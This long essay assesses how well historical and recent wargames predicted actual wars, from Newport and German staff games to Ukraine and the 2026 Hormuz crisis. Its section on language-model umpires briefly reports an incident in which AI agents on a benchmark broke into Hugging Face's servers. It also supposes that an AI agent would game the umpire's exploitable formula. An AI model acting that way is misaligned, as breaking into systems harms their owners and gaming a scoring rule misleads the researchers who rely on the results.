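The way a game represents war may also affect what players are willing to do. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a 2021 study of wargaming at RAND in the 1950s, the political scientist John Emery argues that abstract, computer-assisted games make nuclear use more likely. Players in RAND's political games, who acted as governments and talked through detailed crises, were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Emery worries that players who see a war mainly as numbers are less likely to feel how serious that decision is.

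This is plausible, given that players already tend to be bolder than real commanders. But Emery's evidence is historical, and games from that period differed in their players, designers and purposes as well as in how abstract they were, so the effect of abstraction is hard to isolate. A controlled test would present the same crisis to similar groups, to some as a detailed human story and to others as a table of losses.

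Such a test would also have to separate the effects of abstraction from those of the adjudication method, since a computer can calculate damage in a game where people still speak for governments, and an umpire can run a very abstract game. Even if the detailed version produced more restraint, it would be closer to war only if real leaders were equally restrained.

### Language models as umpires

A language model can now do the umpire's job. Like Verdy's umpire, it can read an order in ordinary words, decide what happens and explain why. It can also do this thousands of times, so researchers can repeat free-form games far more often than with human umpires.

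Epstein tested how much a model's rulings depend on the freedom it has, using 378 player actions from nine matrix-style games. The games concerned an incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players followed fixed scripts. For each action, they claimed odds of success and gave reasons for and against, and a roll of a 20-sided die settled the outcome. Epstein kept the rolls the same and changed only the umpire.

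The rule-bound umpire was a formula. If a player claimed a p% chance of success, the roll had to reach (100 − p)/5 + 1. The formula also raised the roll for each reason in favour and lowered it for each reason against, by at most three in total either way. In one case a player claimed 60%, so the target was 40/5 + 1 = 9. The die showed 10 and the bonus was 2, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the same action without the formula. It set the target at 12 and gave no bonus, so the same roll failed.

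This formula is easy to exploit. A player who claimed a 95% chance for every action would need to roll only a 2. Epstein's scripted players couldn't exploit it, but a human or an AI agent playing to win probably would.

Epstein also ran the same models again on the same actions. When Anthropic's Opus 5 could only adjust the formula's ruling, a method that wargamers call semi-rigid, the second run changed 2.9% of the results, compared with 15.9% when the model set the target itself. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 6.1% and 13.5%. Replacing one model with the other changed only about three percentage points more of the results than running the same model twice, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

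The total number of successes can hide these changes. A panel of four models, using the median of their estimates, reversed 40 of the formula's 378 results. It changed 24 failures to successes and 16 successes to failures, so the total rose only from 271 to 279.

Some of the exercise's conclusions were also fragile. The finding that a new generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work was based on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed whenever Epstein ran a model again. Another finding, based on 190 rulings, changed in only one repeat run, and only in one game.

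The spread of the panel's estimates had almost no correlation (0.02) with how easily a ruling could be overturned. Epstein had expected the panel to disagree most about the rulings that were easiest to overturn, which would have made the spread a useful warning. The models also had the option to report uncertainty, but none used it in 1,511 individual rulings.

Repeated runs will average out much of this inconsistency, but they will not correct a mistaken assumption about war that affects every ruling the model makes. Using the same model as both player and umpire adds another risk. Earlier research that Epstein reviews found that models tend to favour their own writing, so an AI agent might score well because it argues the way the umpire does.

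Epstein's results show how consistent the rulings were but not which were right, because the games had no correct answers to check against and no human umpire ruled on the same actions. A formula can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Epstein plans to have two wargamers judge 40 of those actions without seeing the models' rulings. If they mostly agree with the models, that will be some reason to trust a model as an umpire, although experienced wargamers can also be wrong about war.

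## Which past wargames prepared their players for war, and which misled them?

Historians can compare some wargames with the wars that followed, but the comparison is rarely simple. A war usually differs from the game in several ways at once, and many accounts of the games come from people who already knew how the war had ended.

### Newport and the war with Japan

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College spent most of the year playing wargames. They plotted campaigns on charts and fought battles with lead ships on a tiled floor, while umpires calculated the damage from long tables of figures. Jon Scott Logel, a historian in the college's wargaming department, says in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026) that umpires in the 1930s could take 57 minutes to settle three minutes of fighting. The year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the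 Navy's plan for a war with Japan.

Chester Nimitz, a former student who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, praised these games in a 1960 lecture at the college. He recalled that so many people had fought the war there in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". In the best-known version of the remark, he makes an exception for the kamikaze, Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships. Logel traces that version to letters between Nimitz and the college in 1962. An essay from the Hoover Institution treats the quotation as part of a myth that the college won the Pacific war simply by doing its job well.

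The surviving records support Nimitz on some points. Japan was the enemy in 127 of the 136 recorded campaign games. By the late 1930s the players were advancing towards the Philippines from one island group to the next, much as US forces did from 1943. The battles in the games were less like those in the war. Britain was the enemy in 48 of the 71 games in which lines of battleships met, but the United States did not fight Britain in the war, and aircraft carriers decided many of the major battles with Japan.

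The war also brought surprises that Nimitz didn't mention. The naval historian Norman Friedman said in the Hoover Institution discussion that the college didn't know about Japan's torpedoes, which had a much longer range than American ones. Americans played the Japanese side as Americans would, so the games couldn't show how little effort Japan's navy would put into protecting its ships. In most games, the United States also fought Japan alone, but in the war Japan attacked British and Dutch colonies as well as the Philippines.

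Nimitz had made a more modest claim a few days before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. According to Logel's summary, he told students that they had learned to think about problems in a similar way and to carry out a general plan independently. They could have learned this even if the games had predicted nothing about the war.

The best-documented effect of the games came from one that the US side won. In the 1933 Big Game, the US fleet sailed straight for Manila, as the war plan then required, and beat the Japanese fleet, but most of the American battleships took underwater damage. Captain Van Auken, the college's evaluator, pointed out that Japan could repair its ships at home, while the Americans had no dry dock within reach and would lose their damaged ships at anchor. He also compared the result with games going back to 1928. His report went to the Chief of Naval Operations,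 the Navy's senior officer, who replaced the dash to Manila with a step-by-step advance across the Pacific.

Rubel notes that Newport games had repeatedly shown the need for island bases on the way across the Pacific, but that supporters of a direct thrust prevailed until the mid-1930s. According to Friedman, the Navy kept its plan even after American codebreakers followed a Japanese exercise and learned that Japan knew the plan and had a good answer to it.

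Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that the college's games made an enormous, perhaps decisive, contribution to victory in the Pacific. Van Auken's report is good evidence that they changed the plan, but their effect on the fighting is harder to establish. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Friedman credits the games with teaching officers who weren't aviators, such as Raymond Spruance, what aircraft could do. British officers of the time heard one lecture on naval aviation at their college and played one game, and Friedman considers Britain's record in naval air warfare undistinguished. But the two navies also differed in money, aircraft and organisation. Nearly all senior American admirals had attended the college, so there is no similar group of Americans who missed the games to compare them with.

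### German games before two world wars

German officers relied heavily on wargames, especially after 1919, when the Treaty of Versailles limited their army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and military aircraft. In *German War Gaming*, Vego (2012) credits the games with much of the officers' skill in making quick decisions. The games had a mixed record of predicting what happened in war, and players in a single game could be right about one thing and badly wrong about another.

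In 1905 Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff, directed a game in which Germany fought Russia, France and Britain. In the east, the Russian side made mistakes much like those of the real Russian generals in August 1914, and lost much as they did at Tannenberg and the Masurian Lakes. In the west, the French and British attacked through Belgium and surrendered near Liège. In the real war, Germany invaded Belgium, and the fighting in the west lasted four years.

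Schlieffen's successor, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, gamed a German invasion through Belgium. He found that two of his armies would run out of ammunition two days before the campaign ended, and formed two motorised ammunition battalions to supply them. But these games left out diplomacy and the campaign's other political effects. The Germans were surprised when the real invasion brought Britain into the war and led Belgian civilians to destroy their own railways.

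In April 1914, Russian officers also rehearsed an invasion of East Prussia with two armies in a wargame, according to *The Art of War(games)* (Breeze, 2025). The officers playing Germany held up the northern army with a small force and surrounded the southern one. Four months later, the real Russian armies seem to have followed the same plan. The Germans responded as the players had, and Russia suffered more than 120,000 casualties at Tannenberg. Breeze takes this story from later histories, so it may have become neater in the retelling.

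Wargames in 1918 indicated that Germany's last offensives had only a slim chance of decisive success, but the high command attacked anyway. The decision may still have been reasonable, because American troops were arriving in France and waiting also looked likely to end in defeat.

Before the attack on France in May 1940, German staffs used games to study roads, timing and orders, including where each column of tanks would be as it crossed the wooded Ardennes. Georg-Hans Reinhardt, a corps commander, discovered that the plan required his corps to make a complicated and risky move around its neighbours. Another corps commander, Heinz Guderian, crossed the river Meuse using the order from his game, with only the date and time changed. His superiors had arranged a different pattern of bombing, but their order reached the squadrons too late, so the pilots flew the attack they had rehearsed. This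 was near transfer, because the game and the real attack were almost the same.

Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, took one good lesson and one doubtful one from a wargame in the winter of 1938–39. He correctly concluded that he had far too few U-boats to do serious harm to British trade, and he later asked for at least 300. The game also suggested that nobody could direct a group of U-boats from a headquarters on land, but Dönitz did so by radio during the war. The convoy escorts facing his U-boats learned to fight back partly through games at Britain's Western Approaches Tactical Unit.

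A Luftwaffe game in May 1939 anticipated much of the air war over Britain. The participants concluded that Germany could not win quickly from the air, that Britain's warning network would give its fighters time to prepare, and that attacking those fighters would bring heavy losses. They also expected terror raids on London to have a catastrophic effect. They had identified the bombers' short range as a problem, but by the summer of 1940 Germany had eased it by capturing airfields in France. German commanders therefore had some reason to think the game was out of date.

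The players in the game that German Army Group South held in February 1941, before the invasion of the Soviet Union, made a different mistake. They may have judged the fighting well, but they underestimated the number of Soviet divisions. They predicted that the Germans would destroy some 240 divisions and leave 60, for a total of about 300. The Germans did destroy 248, about 3% more than predicted, but they then faced another 220, for a total of 468.

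Planners also calculated in December 1940 that the Soviet army could not mount a strategic counterattack after its first losses, but it mounted one outside Moscow a year later. After a game about supplies, two senior staff officers raised the need for special winter clothing, but Hitler dismissed the problem because he expected to win before winter.

### Beck's warning in 1938

Ludwig Beck, chief of the Army General Staff, used the same methods to argue against a war. In 1938, as Hitler prepared to attack Czechoslovakia, Beck tried to show him the risks with a wargame. That June he also replaced the yearly staff ride with a written study. He calculated that about 30 German divisions could defeat Czechoslovakia in three weeks, but that France and Britain would certainly join the war and the United States might follow. He expected the result to be catastrophic for Germany and Europe. Hitler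 replied that the armed forces had to carry out his orders, not discuss them, and Beck resigned in August.

Vego judges that Beck was wrong to predict a catastrophe in the short term. In September, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Czechoslovak borderlands, and no war followed. But Beck was warning about what would happen if Germany attacked, and Germany got the territory without attacking. Munich suggests he underestimated how much France and Britain would concede to avoid a war, but it doesn't show what they would have done after an invasion.

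When Germany invaded Poland a year later, Britain and France declared war, and by 1945 Germany had suffered the catastrophe Beck feared. He deserves only partial credit for foresight, because a warning of eventual disaster with no date is very hard to prove wrong.

### Casualty forecasts before the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. Before a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out, analysts tried to estimate how many Americans would die. Joshua Epstein, then at the Brookings Institution, used a computer model of attrition to forecast between about 3,300 and 16,000 American casualties, including roughly 1,000 to 4,100 deaths. The Center for Defense Information, a research group, expected about 10,000 deaths. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and about 150 Americans died in battle during the whole conflict, including those killed by accident.

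These forecasts came from combat simulations and expert judgement, not from wargames. Some experts did much better, including the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted a short ground war with fewer than 1,000 American deaths.

Iraq had thousands of tanks and an army with years of experience against Iran, and the high casualty forecasts generally assumed that this army would put up a serious fight. After more than five weeks of bombing, many Iraqi soldiers had deserted, and tens of thousands surrendered when the ground attack came. A model that assumes 40 enemy battalions will fight, when only 10 do, will greatly overestimate the attacker's losses even if its figures for every gun and tank are right.

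Many of the Iraqis who did fight were poorly trained, and they faced tanks that outranged their weapons. Analysts still disagree about how much the bombing, better weapons and Iraqi mistakes each contributed to the result.

A planner deciding how many hospital beds to send should prepare for more casualties than she expects, because running out of beds is much worse than having some to spare. If her figure turns out to be too high, we would need to know whether she meant it as the most likely outcome or as a bad case to judge it fairly.

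### The Japanese game before Midway

In the spring of 1942, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet wargamed its plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll in the central Pacific. In the best-known account, an umpire's dice gave American bombers nine hits, which sank two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who was in charge of the game, cut the hits to three, so that only one carrier sank, and later brought that one back for the next stage. About a month later, American dive-bombers sank four Japanese carriers in the actual battle. Writers often use the story to show how overconfident the Japanese navy had become.

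The story comes from a memoir by Mitsuo Fuchida, who led the air attack on Pearl Harbor, and Masatake Okumiya. Historians have become wary of Fuchida. In *Shattered Sword* (2005), Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed that he was wrong about important parts of the battle, including his claim that the Japanese carriers were minutes away from launching a decisive strike. But according to the memoir, Okumiya was the umpire who rolled the dice, so its account of the wargame may be first-hand.

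Even if the story is true, the umpires may have been right to overrule the dice, as Rubel thinks they were. The hits came from bombers in level flight, which had generally done badly against ships, so the result was a fluke. The real battle bears this out, since aircraft based on Midway didn't hit a single Japanese carrier. If the umpires had let the result stand, the staff might have learned to fear the wrong aircraft.

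Rubel considers another moment in the game more serious, when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the Japanese raid on Midway. The planners seem to have ignored the question, because the plan depended on surprise and they had no time to write another. They didn't even order more searches to the north-east, where the American carriers were waiting. Rubel's evidence also comes from Fuchida's memoir, so it deserves the same caution as the story about the dice.

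Friedman said in a Hoover Institution discussion that the Japanese staff played out its own operation and then asked what might go wrong, whereas at Newport each side was free to ruin the other's plan. The Japanese may also have trusted their results too much. According to *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, an article on the maritime security website CIMSEC, Japanese officers between the wars came to use insights from games as evidence. German doctrine, by contrast, treated a game's outcome as one example and never as proof.

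### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 combined a wargame with live exercises. It involved thousands of people and cost about $250 million, according to Breeze. Blue represented US forces in the Persian Gulf, and Red represented a country resembling Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired US Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red.

Van Riper, commanding Red, struck first with missiles and small boats and sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes. The controllers ruled that this would not have happened and refloated the ships. They then restricted what Red could do. By Van Riper's account, they made him leave his air defences exposed and forbade him to shoot at aircraft carrying Blue's troops. He gave up command because he thought Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy".

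The organisers had a reasonable defence of the restart. Real troops were waiting to carry out live exercises, and US Joint Forces Command, which ran the event, also wanted to test new ways of planning and commanding operations. General Peter Pace, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that if an opponent killed him on the first day, it was better to revive him and get 13 more days of experiment. Senior officers denied that anyone had fixed the result.

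Restarting a game doesn't weaken the evidence if the report counts the first result and treats the later play as a separate trial. The limits on Red are harder to defend. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its final report that it had constrained Red so much that the ending was scripted and Blue's victory was assured. The later play may still have taught Blue's staff something about their procedures, but it could not show that Blue's methods would defeat an enemy who was free to resist.

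Breeze goes further and argues that leaders wanted only lessons that would support an invasion of Iraq. This is hard to establish. Congress had required the exercise in 2000, well before the government was planning that war, and Breeze tells the story mainly from the critics' side.

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 didn't test Red's opening strike, because Iraq had no navy or missile force capable of attempting it. Breeze sees a parallel in the cheap, unconventional methods that later caused the US military so much trouble there. The resemblance is loose, since insurgents' roadside bombs pose a very different problem from missiles fired at a fleet. We also can't tell from a single run how much of Red's success came from a good plan and how much from the way the computer model handled missiles and ship defences.

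### Five causes of mismatch

Most differences between these games and the wars that followed have one or more of five causes. The table gives an example of each cause and a step that might have helped.

| Cause | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | German players in 1941 allowed for about 300 Soviet divisions, and the invaders met 468 | Playing again with a much larger Soviet army |
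| Wrong assumptions about the enemy's will | High casualty forecasts in 1991 assumed that most Iraqi units would fight hard | Running the model again with many units surrendering |
| Missing politics | German games before 1914 left out the reaction to an invasion of Belgium | Adding players for Britain and Belgium |
| Interference with results | Controllers in 2002 restricted Red until Blue was sure to win | Reporting every restriction along with the result |
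| Sound warnings ignored | Russia kept the plan that had failed in its game of April 1914 | Requiring commanders to answer the warning before approving the plan |

When a wargame produces a sound warning and commanders ignore it, the failure is theirs, not the game's. Russia's defeat in the battle therefore doesn't make its game a bad one. But the warning that mattered is easy to pick out once people know how the war ended. Beforehand, a commander may hear dozens of warnings, most of which will never come true, and can't redesign the plan around all of them.

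### Why remembered hits prove little

Suppose Colonel Reyes's staff college plays 100 games in the 20 years before a war. In each game the players raise five possible surprises, such as a blocked strait or a neutral country joining the enemy, for a total of 500. Suppose also that the players have no special insight and each surprise has a 1% chance of happening.

The college should still expect five of these surprises to happen (500 × 0.01). If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. After the war, officers will remember the five games that seemed to predict it, and few people will mention the 495 whose surprises never happened.

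Suppose instead that the players do have some insight, and each surprise they raise has a 3% chance of happening. The college should then expect 15 hits. But a historian who has heard only about the five most impressive hits can't tell whether the players had insight. She would need to know how many surprises the players raised and how likely each one seemed at the time.

This information is rarely available. Records of about 318 games played at Newport between the wars survive, but others are lost, and there is no count of all the outcomes the players considered. There is a hint of the difficulty in Nimitz's remark. If enough people fight a war in enough different ways, one of the games will probably resemble the real war. Such a game can still be useful, because officers may react faster to a situation they have met before. But the resemblance doesn't show that anyone learned from the games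 which situation to expect.

People remember failures selectively too. The Midway game and Millennium Challenge are famous partly because they make good stories about arrogance. People are unlikely to write much about a game in which the umpires behaved properly and the war went roughly as expected.

A useful warning can also look like a false prediction. Van Auken warned in 1933 that a dash to Manila would ruin the American fleet. The Navy changed its plan and the fleet never made the dash, so the disaster didn't happen. If historians counted only the predictions that came true, they would give him no credit for the warning.

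## How did wargames compare with the wars in Ukraine and Iran?

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University, a college for US officers, ran a four-day wargame about the first days of such an invasion. James Lacey, Tim Barrick and Nathan Barrick compared the game with the real war in *The Wargame Before the War*, an article in War on the Rocks. One of them had run the game, and the other two had played the Ukrainian and Russian forces. They wrote the article on about the fifth day of the war, when nobody knew how the invasion would end.

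### The first five days in Ukraine

| | In the game | In the war, to about day five |
|---|---|---|
| North | Russian forces advanced from Belarus on both sides of the river Dnieper | They did the same, but pushed harder on the western side, towards Kyiv |
| East | One Russian army went round Kharkiv to the north while another approached the city | Russian forces attempted the same moves |
| South | Russia's fastest advance came out of Crimea and reached Kherson | The fastest advance again came out of Crimea, but it stalled for a time at Kherson and part of it turned towards Mariupol |
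| Air and missile strikes | Russia concentrated on Ukraine's air force and air defences before sending in its main ground forces | Russia made about as many strikes on the first day, but spread them over many kinds of target and attacked on the ground at once |
| Ukraine's air force | Russia had virtually wiped it out by day three | It was still flying more than 30 missions a day |
| Kharkiv's defenders | Three brigades left the city to counterattack, and Russia destroyed one of them | They appear to have stayed in the city, which held out |

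The wargamed routes of the Russian advance closely matched the real ones. These routes were partly predictable, because Russian troops had already massed on Ukraine's borders and Western governments had publicly warned of an attack. Armoured columns also need roads and bridges, and the southern stretch of the Dnieper has only two bridges, so both sides were likely to fight over them however the war unfolded.

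The players did better on a less obvious question, how much firepower Russia would use. The Russian players held back most of their firepower, although most analysts had expected Russia to overwhelm the Ukrainian army with artillery and missiles. The players also spared Ukraine's regional headquarters so that commanders there could pass on an order to surrender. Lacey and his co-authors thought the real Russian leaders had reasoned in much the same way.

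The game differed most from the real war in the air. In the game, Russia lost 30 to 40 aircraft but gained control of the sky, and its ground forces then advanced with strong air support. Perhaps the Russian players chose better targets than the real Russian commanders, in which case the game may have been right about what a concentrated attack would achieve. Or perhaps the game made Ukraine's aircraft too easy to destroy. We can't tell which from the war, because Russia never tried the players' plan.

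Some of the game's resemblance to the real war came from its time limit. The Russian players wanted a longer bombardment, but they had only four days to play, so they sent in their ground forces sooner. They hurried the assault on Kherson for the same reason.

Lacey and his co-authors wrote that almost everything in the war so far had either happened in the game or come up in the players' discussions. This is a generous standard, and as with the remembered hits from Newport, we don't know how many of the moves the players discussed never happened.

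The game also left out the strategic level of the war, such as Germany's decision on whether to send anti-tank weapons. The organisers acknowledged that it was hard to account for President Zelensky's courage and its effect on Ukrainians' will to fight. On the fifth day they still expected the Russian army to learn from its mistakes and renew its advance, but by early April it had withdrawn from around Kyiv.

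### A second game with longer turns

When the war entered its second month, the same team reopened the game and made each turn represent three months instead of a day. They described the results for the Modern War Institute (2022), a research centre at the US Military Academy. They began by assuming that Russia would wear Ukraine down over about four months and occupy the whole country, but found as they played that Russia didn't have the forces to do this. All the teams concluded that the war was heading for a stalemate unless there was a negotiated settlement.

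In this case, the players discovered that their assumption was wrong. They were also right that Russia would struggle to capture another major city, and much of the later fighting was slow and caused heavy losses, as they had described. But they were wrong to think Ukraine was too weak to retake occupied territory. It recovered a large area around Kharkiv in September 2022.

The team also thought that Russia's economy would probably collapse quickly if tight sanctions continued, leaving Russia unable to fight for even a year. Russia was still fighting in the war's third year. But the forecast depended on sanctions against Russian energy, and Russia kept selling oil, so events didn't fully test it.

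One of the team's calculations shows why long forecasts are unreliable. According to public reports, Ukraine had more than 50 armed drones on near-constant patrol. The team assumed that one drone in ten would destroy a Russian vehicle each day, which comes to 150 vehicles a month (50 × 0.1 × 30) and 1,350 in nine months. They considered this rate a gross underestimate. But if Russia improved its air defences after the first month and halved the rate, the nine-month total would be 750 (150 + 8 × 75), or 600 fewer. In a four-day game, halving the rate would change the total by only ten vehicles.

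Political decisions were also hard to forecast. The player acting as Vladimir Putin overruled his generals, who wanted to concentrate on eastern Ukraine, and used his reserves on a failed drive towards Odesa. The real Russian government had announced a shift to the east only days before the team published its results.

### RAND's Baltic games

RAND had also gamed a Russian invasion, but of the Baltic states. *Rethinking Russia's Threat to NATO* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) reported that in games held in 2014 and 2015, Russian forces could reach the capitals of Estonia and Latvia in less than 60 hours. The real Russian army did so much worse in Ukraine that a group of RAND wargamers met in mid-2022 to discuss why. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) summarised their conclusions.

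They attribute part of the difference to decisions by Russia's leaders, who expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse. As a result, the leaders didn't prepare for a hard fight, and their forces didn't follow Russia's own planning principles. The designers of the Baltic games had reasonably assumed that Russia would prepare more seriously for a war against NATO, and Gentile and colleagues warn against expecting Russia to make the same mistake again. In the Baltic games, Russia also greatly outnumbered the defenders on the ground and had an even larger advantage in armour and artillery.

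Other differences cast doubt on the games' assumptions about Russian forces. Those forces had supply problems from early in the war, which makes a rapid advance to the Baltic capitals look less feasible. The troops were also less well trained and equipped than the wargamers had expected, and they couldn't repeat on a large scale what they had done in smaller operations in Syria and eastern Ukraine. If supply problems halved the speed of a Russian advance, a 60-hour journey would take 120 hours, and NATO would have two and a half more days to send help.

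These wargamers were reviewing their own work and comparing games about one war with a different war. The fighting in Ukraine doesn't show that the 60-hour estimate was wrong, but it does give RAND good reason to replay the Baltic games with a range of assumptions about Russian supply and skill.

### What analysts counted before the invasion

Overestimates of Russia also appeared outside wargames. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a 2024 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argue that leading experts greatly overestimated Russia, dismissed Ukraine's chances and were remarkably confident. They add that this pessimism discouraged Western governments from arming Ukraine before the invasion. If so, the forecast of a Russian victory could have made one more likely.

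The historian Hew Strachan wrote a foreword to their report, which NIPP (2024), a US policy institute, later excerpted. Strachan traces the error partly to a habit of counting troops and equipment. On paper, Russia had 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, or about 4.3 to 1. But a press report in December 2021 put only 175,000 Russian troops near the border, fewer than Ukraine's whole active force. Ukraine couldn't put all its troops at the front either, so the true ratio is uncertain, but it was far below 4.3 to 1.

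Strachan thinks analysts neglected will and morale because they are much harder to count. British advisers who trained Ukrainian troops had written reports about their work. Officials filed these reports under defence relations and didn't share them at a higher level, so nobody used them to judge how well Ukraine might fight.

In *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, Bettina Renz (2023) writes that specialists were far from agreeing that Russia would win quickly. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, many had warned against exaggerating its strength, but politicians and pundits paid little attention. She also argues that assessing an army's strengths and weaknesses is very different from predicting how a particular war will go. For example, poor morale and leadership hadn't stopped Russia from achieving its aims in Crimea or Syria.

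Renz is right that nobody could have calculated the effect of Ukrainian morale in advance. But when an important factor is so hard to measure, a forecaster should give a wide range of outcomes. Experts can therefore be excused for getting the outcome wrong, but not for being certain of it. An article in War on the Rocks makes a different point against O'Brien, that Russia departed from its own doctrine. As with the Baltic games, analysts may have judged the army fairly well but failed to foresee how badly its leaders would use it.

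Some people inside Russia foresaw a hard war. Roger McDermott describes two of them in *Did Russia's General Staff Miss Warnings of a Hard Campaign in Ukraine?*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. On 3 February 2022, Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel who had served on the General Staff, published an article in a military journal that senior officers read. He wrote that Ukrainians would fight, that Russia couldn't count on controlling the air, that the West would send huge quantities of weapons, and that large cities would favour the weaker side. A few days earlier, Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, had published an open letter to Putin predicting heavy losses and sanctions.

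Khodarenok was right about Ukrainian will and outside support, neither of which the Marine Corps University game was designed to study. He was one commentator among many, so this doesn't show that articles are better forecasts than games. Neither man helped plan the invasion. McDermott thinks the General Staff probably knew of their warnings, but there is no public record of what it thought of them.

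### Games about the Strait of Hormuz

Before 2026, about a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow waterway between Iran and Oman. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by attacking ships and neighbouring countries. Within 24 hours, traffic through the strait had fallen 81% from its level on 22 February, according to figures in Neda Bolourchi's article for the Modern War Institute.

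Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz hasn't returned to normal. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (3 December) counts only ships with their tracking signals on. Many ships turn theirs off, so the true figure is higher. Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) cites an estimate that crude oil exports through the strait in early October were about 40% below the pre-war level, with most tankers relying on naval escorts or shuttle arrangements.

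Many American officials had rehearsed this crisis in wargames. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes years of US government games, some at the Pentagon with dozens of officers and policymakers. Participants said they had repeatedly concluded that Iran would respond to a major US attack by closing the strait. Dennis Ross, a senior official under President Obama, said they had focused on the strait first "every single time".

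In *I Wargamed Iran for Obama. This Is the Worst-Case Scenario*, Ilan Goldenberg (2026) describes games he helped run over 15 years. While a conflict remained limited, the Iranian side usually held back to avoid a full war with the United States. The Iranian side attacked US bases, shipping and oil facilities once the United States joined in directly and the Iranian government feared for its survival.

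Other sources suggest that planners considered a closure of the Strait of Hormuz very unlikely. Matisek and Bazilian's *End of the Uncontested Sea* (2026) says that wargames had treated it that way for decades. According to Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* (2026), experts who ran energy exercises in 2007 and 2022 considered a full closure but didn't model it, because they thought it too improbable or too large to manage.

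These accounts may be more compatible than they look. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that the United States launches a major attack on Iran, and an 80% chance that Iran would close the strait in response. The chance of a closure by this route is then 4% a year (0.05 × 0.8). An energy planner might reasonably call that unlikely, but a president deciding whether to attack needs to know the 80% figure.

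Even people who did model a closure could badly underestimate how long it would last. *If Iran Provokes an Energy Crisis*, a report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, describes a game that began with a blockade in January 2007. Its designers assumed that Iran might close the strait completely for up to a week, after which some shipping would slowly resume. Heritage's *Blocking Strait of Hormuz* reports that oil prices roughly doubled during a blockade in both this game and a similar exercise by the consultancy IHS. Just over two weeks into the real war, oil cost more than $100 a barrel, according to Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations. That was over 50% more than in February, when tensions began to rise and oil cost about $65. The price estimates from the two exercises were therefore much closer to events than Heritage's assumption about how long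 the closure would last.

American planners also misjudged how Iran would close the strait. They expected Iran to fill it with mines, which would have stopped Iran's own oil exports too. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had said in June 2025 that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran. Iran instead relied mainly on drones and missiles, which it could aim at other countries' ships while its own tankers kept sailing, until the United States began blocking Iranian shipping in April. Iran did lay dozens of mines during a later ceasefire, but only in a narrow part of the strait.

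*How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* (Ewers and Tabatabai, 2026), by two Middle East specialists, lists other errors. Analysts had generally expected Iran to close the strait only as a last resort. They had also expected it to spare neighbours such as Oman, but it attacked all six Gulf Arab states on the first day. The militias allied with Iran did less than analysts had predicted. But analysts were right that the Iranian government would survive the loss of its leaders and that hardliners might gain power.

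Most accounts of the Pentagon games come from participants who spoke after the strait had closed and who may remember their good predictions better than their bad ones. The government hasn't published the games themselves. But some written warnings predate the war. Small Wars Journal's *Hormuz and Gallipoli* (2026) quotes a 2011 CNA study, based on history rather than a game, that raised the possibility that Iran would emerge "militarily weaker, but politically and strategically stronger".

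### Who heard the warnings

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Trump in several briefings before the war that Iran might close the strait with mines, drones and missiles. People with knowledge of the discussions told this to the Wall Street Journal for a March 2026 report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They said Trump acknowledged the risk but expected Iran to give in first, and thought the US military could cope if it didn't. He and his advisers also discussed escorting tankers and reopening the strait by force.

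Israel Hayom's *Trump received a warning on Iran fallout* (2026) summarises a later Wall Street Journal report that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, gave Trump a similar warning days before the attack. At a Senate hearing on 18 March, she repeatedly avoided saying what she had told the president, as Fortune (2026) reported. But she and CIA director John Ratcliffe testified that their agencies had regularly briefed the administration on how Iran would respond, according to The Washington Times (2026).

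The administration denies that the closure caught it unprepared. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said the Pentagon had been planning for it for decades and that the operation was meant to destroy Iran's ability to close the strait. Olivia Wales, another spokeswoman, said US forces had destroyed many mines and more than 40 mine-laying vessels.

This may be true, but it doesn't show that the preparations were adequate, since Iran closed the strait mainly with other weapons. Newsfirst's *Trump Administration Underestimated Iran War's Impact* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, also cites sources saying the Pentagon and the National Security Council had significantly underestimated Iran's willingness to act. Officials may have planned for a closure without really expecting one.

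If a game's designers leave out a danger, the players can't warn anyone about it. The energy exercises of 2007 and 2022 had this fault because they couldn't show what a long, full closure of the strait would do. The Pentagon games don't seem to have had it, since their players identified the danger, and Caine apparently told the president about it. If the reports are accurate, the president knew that Iran could close the strait but didn't believe it would hold out long enough to do so.

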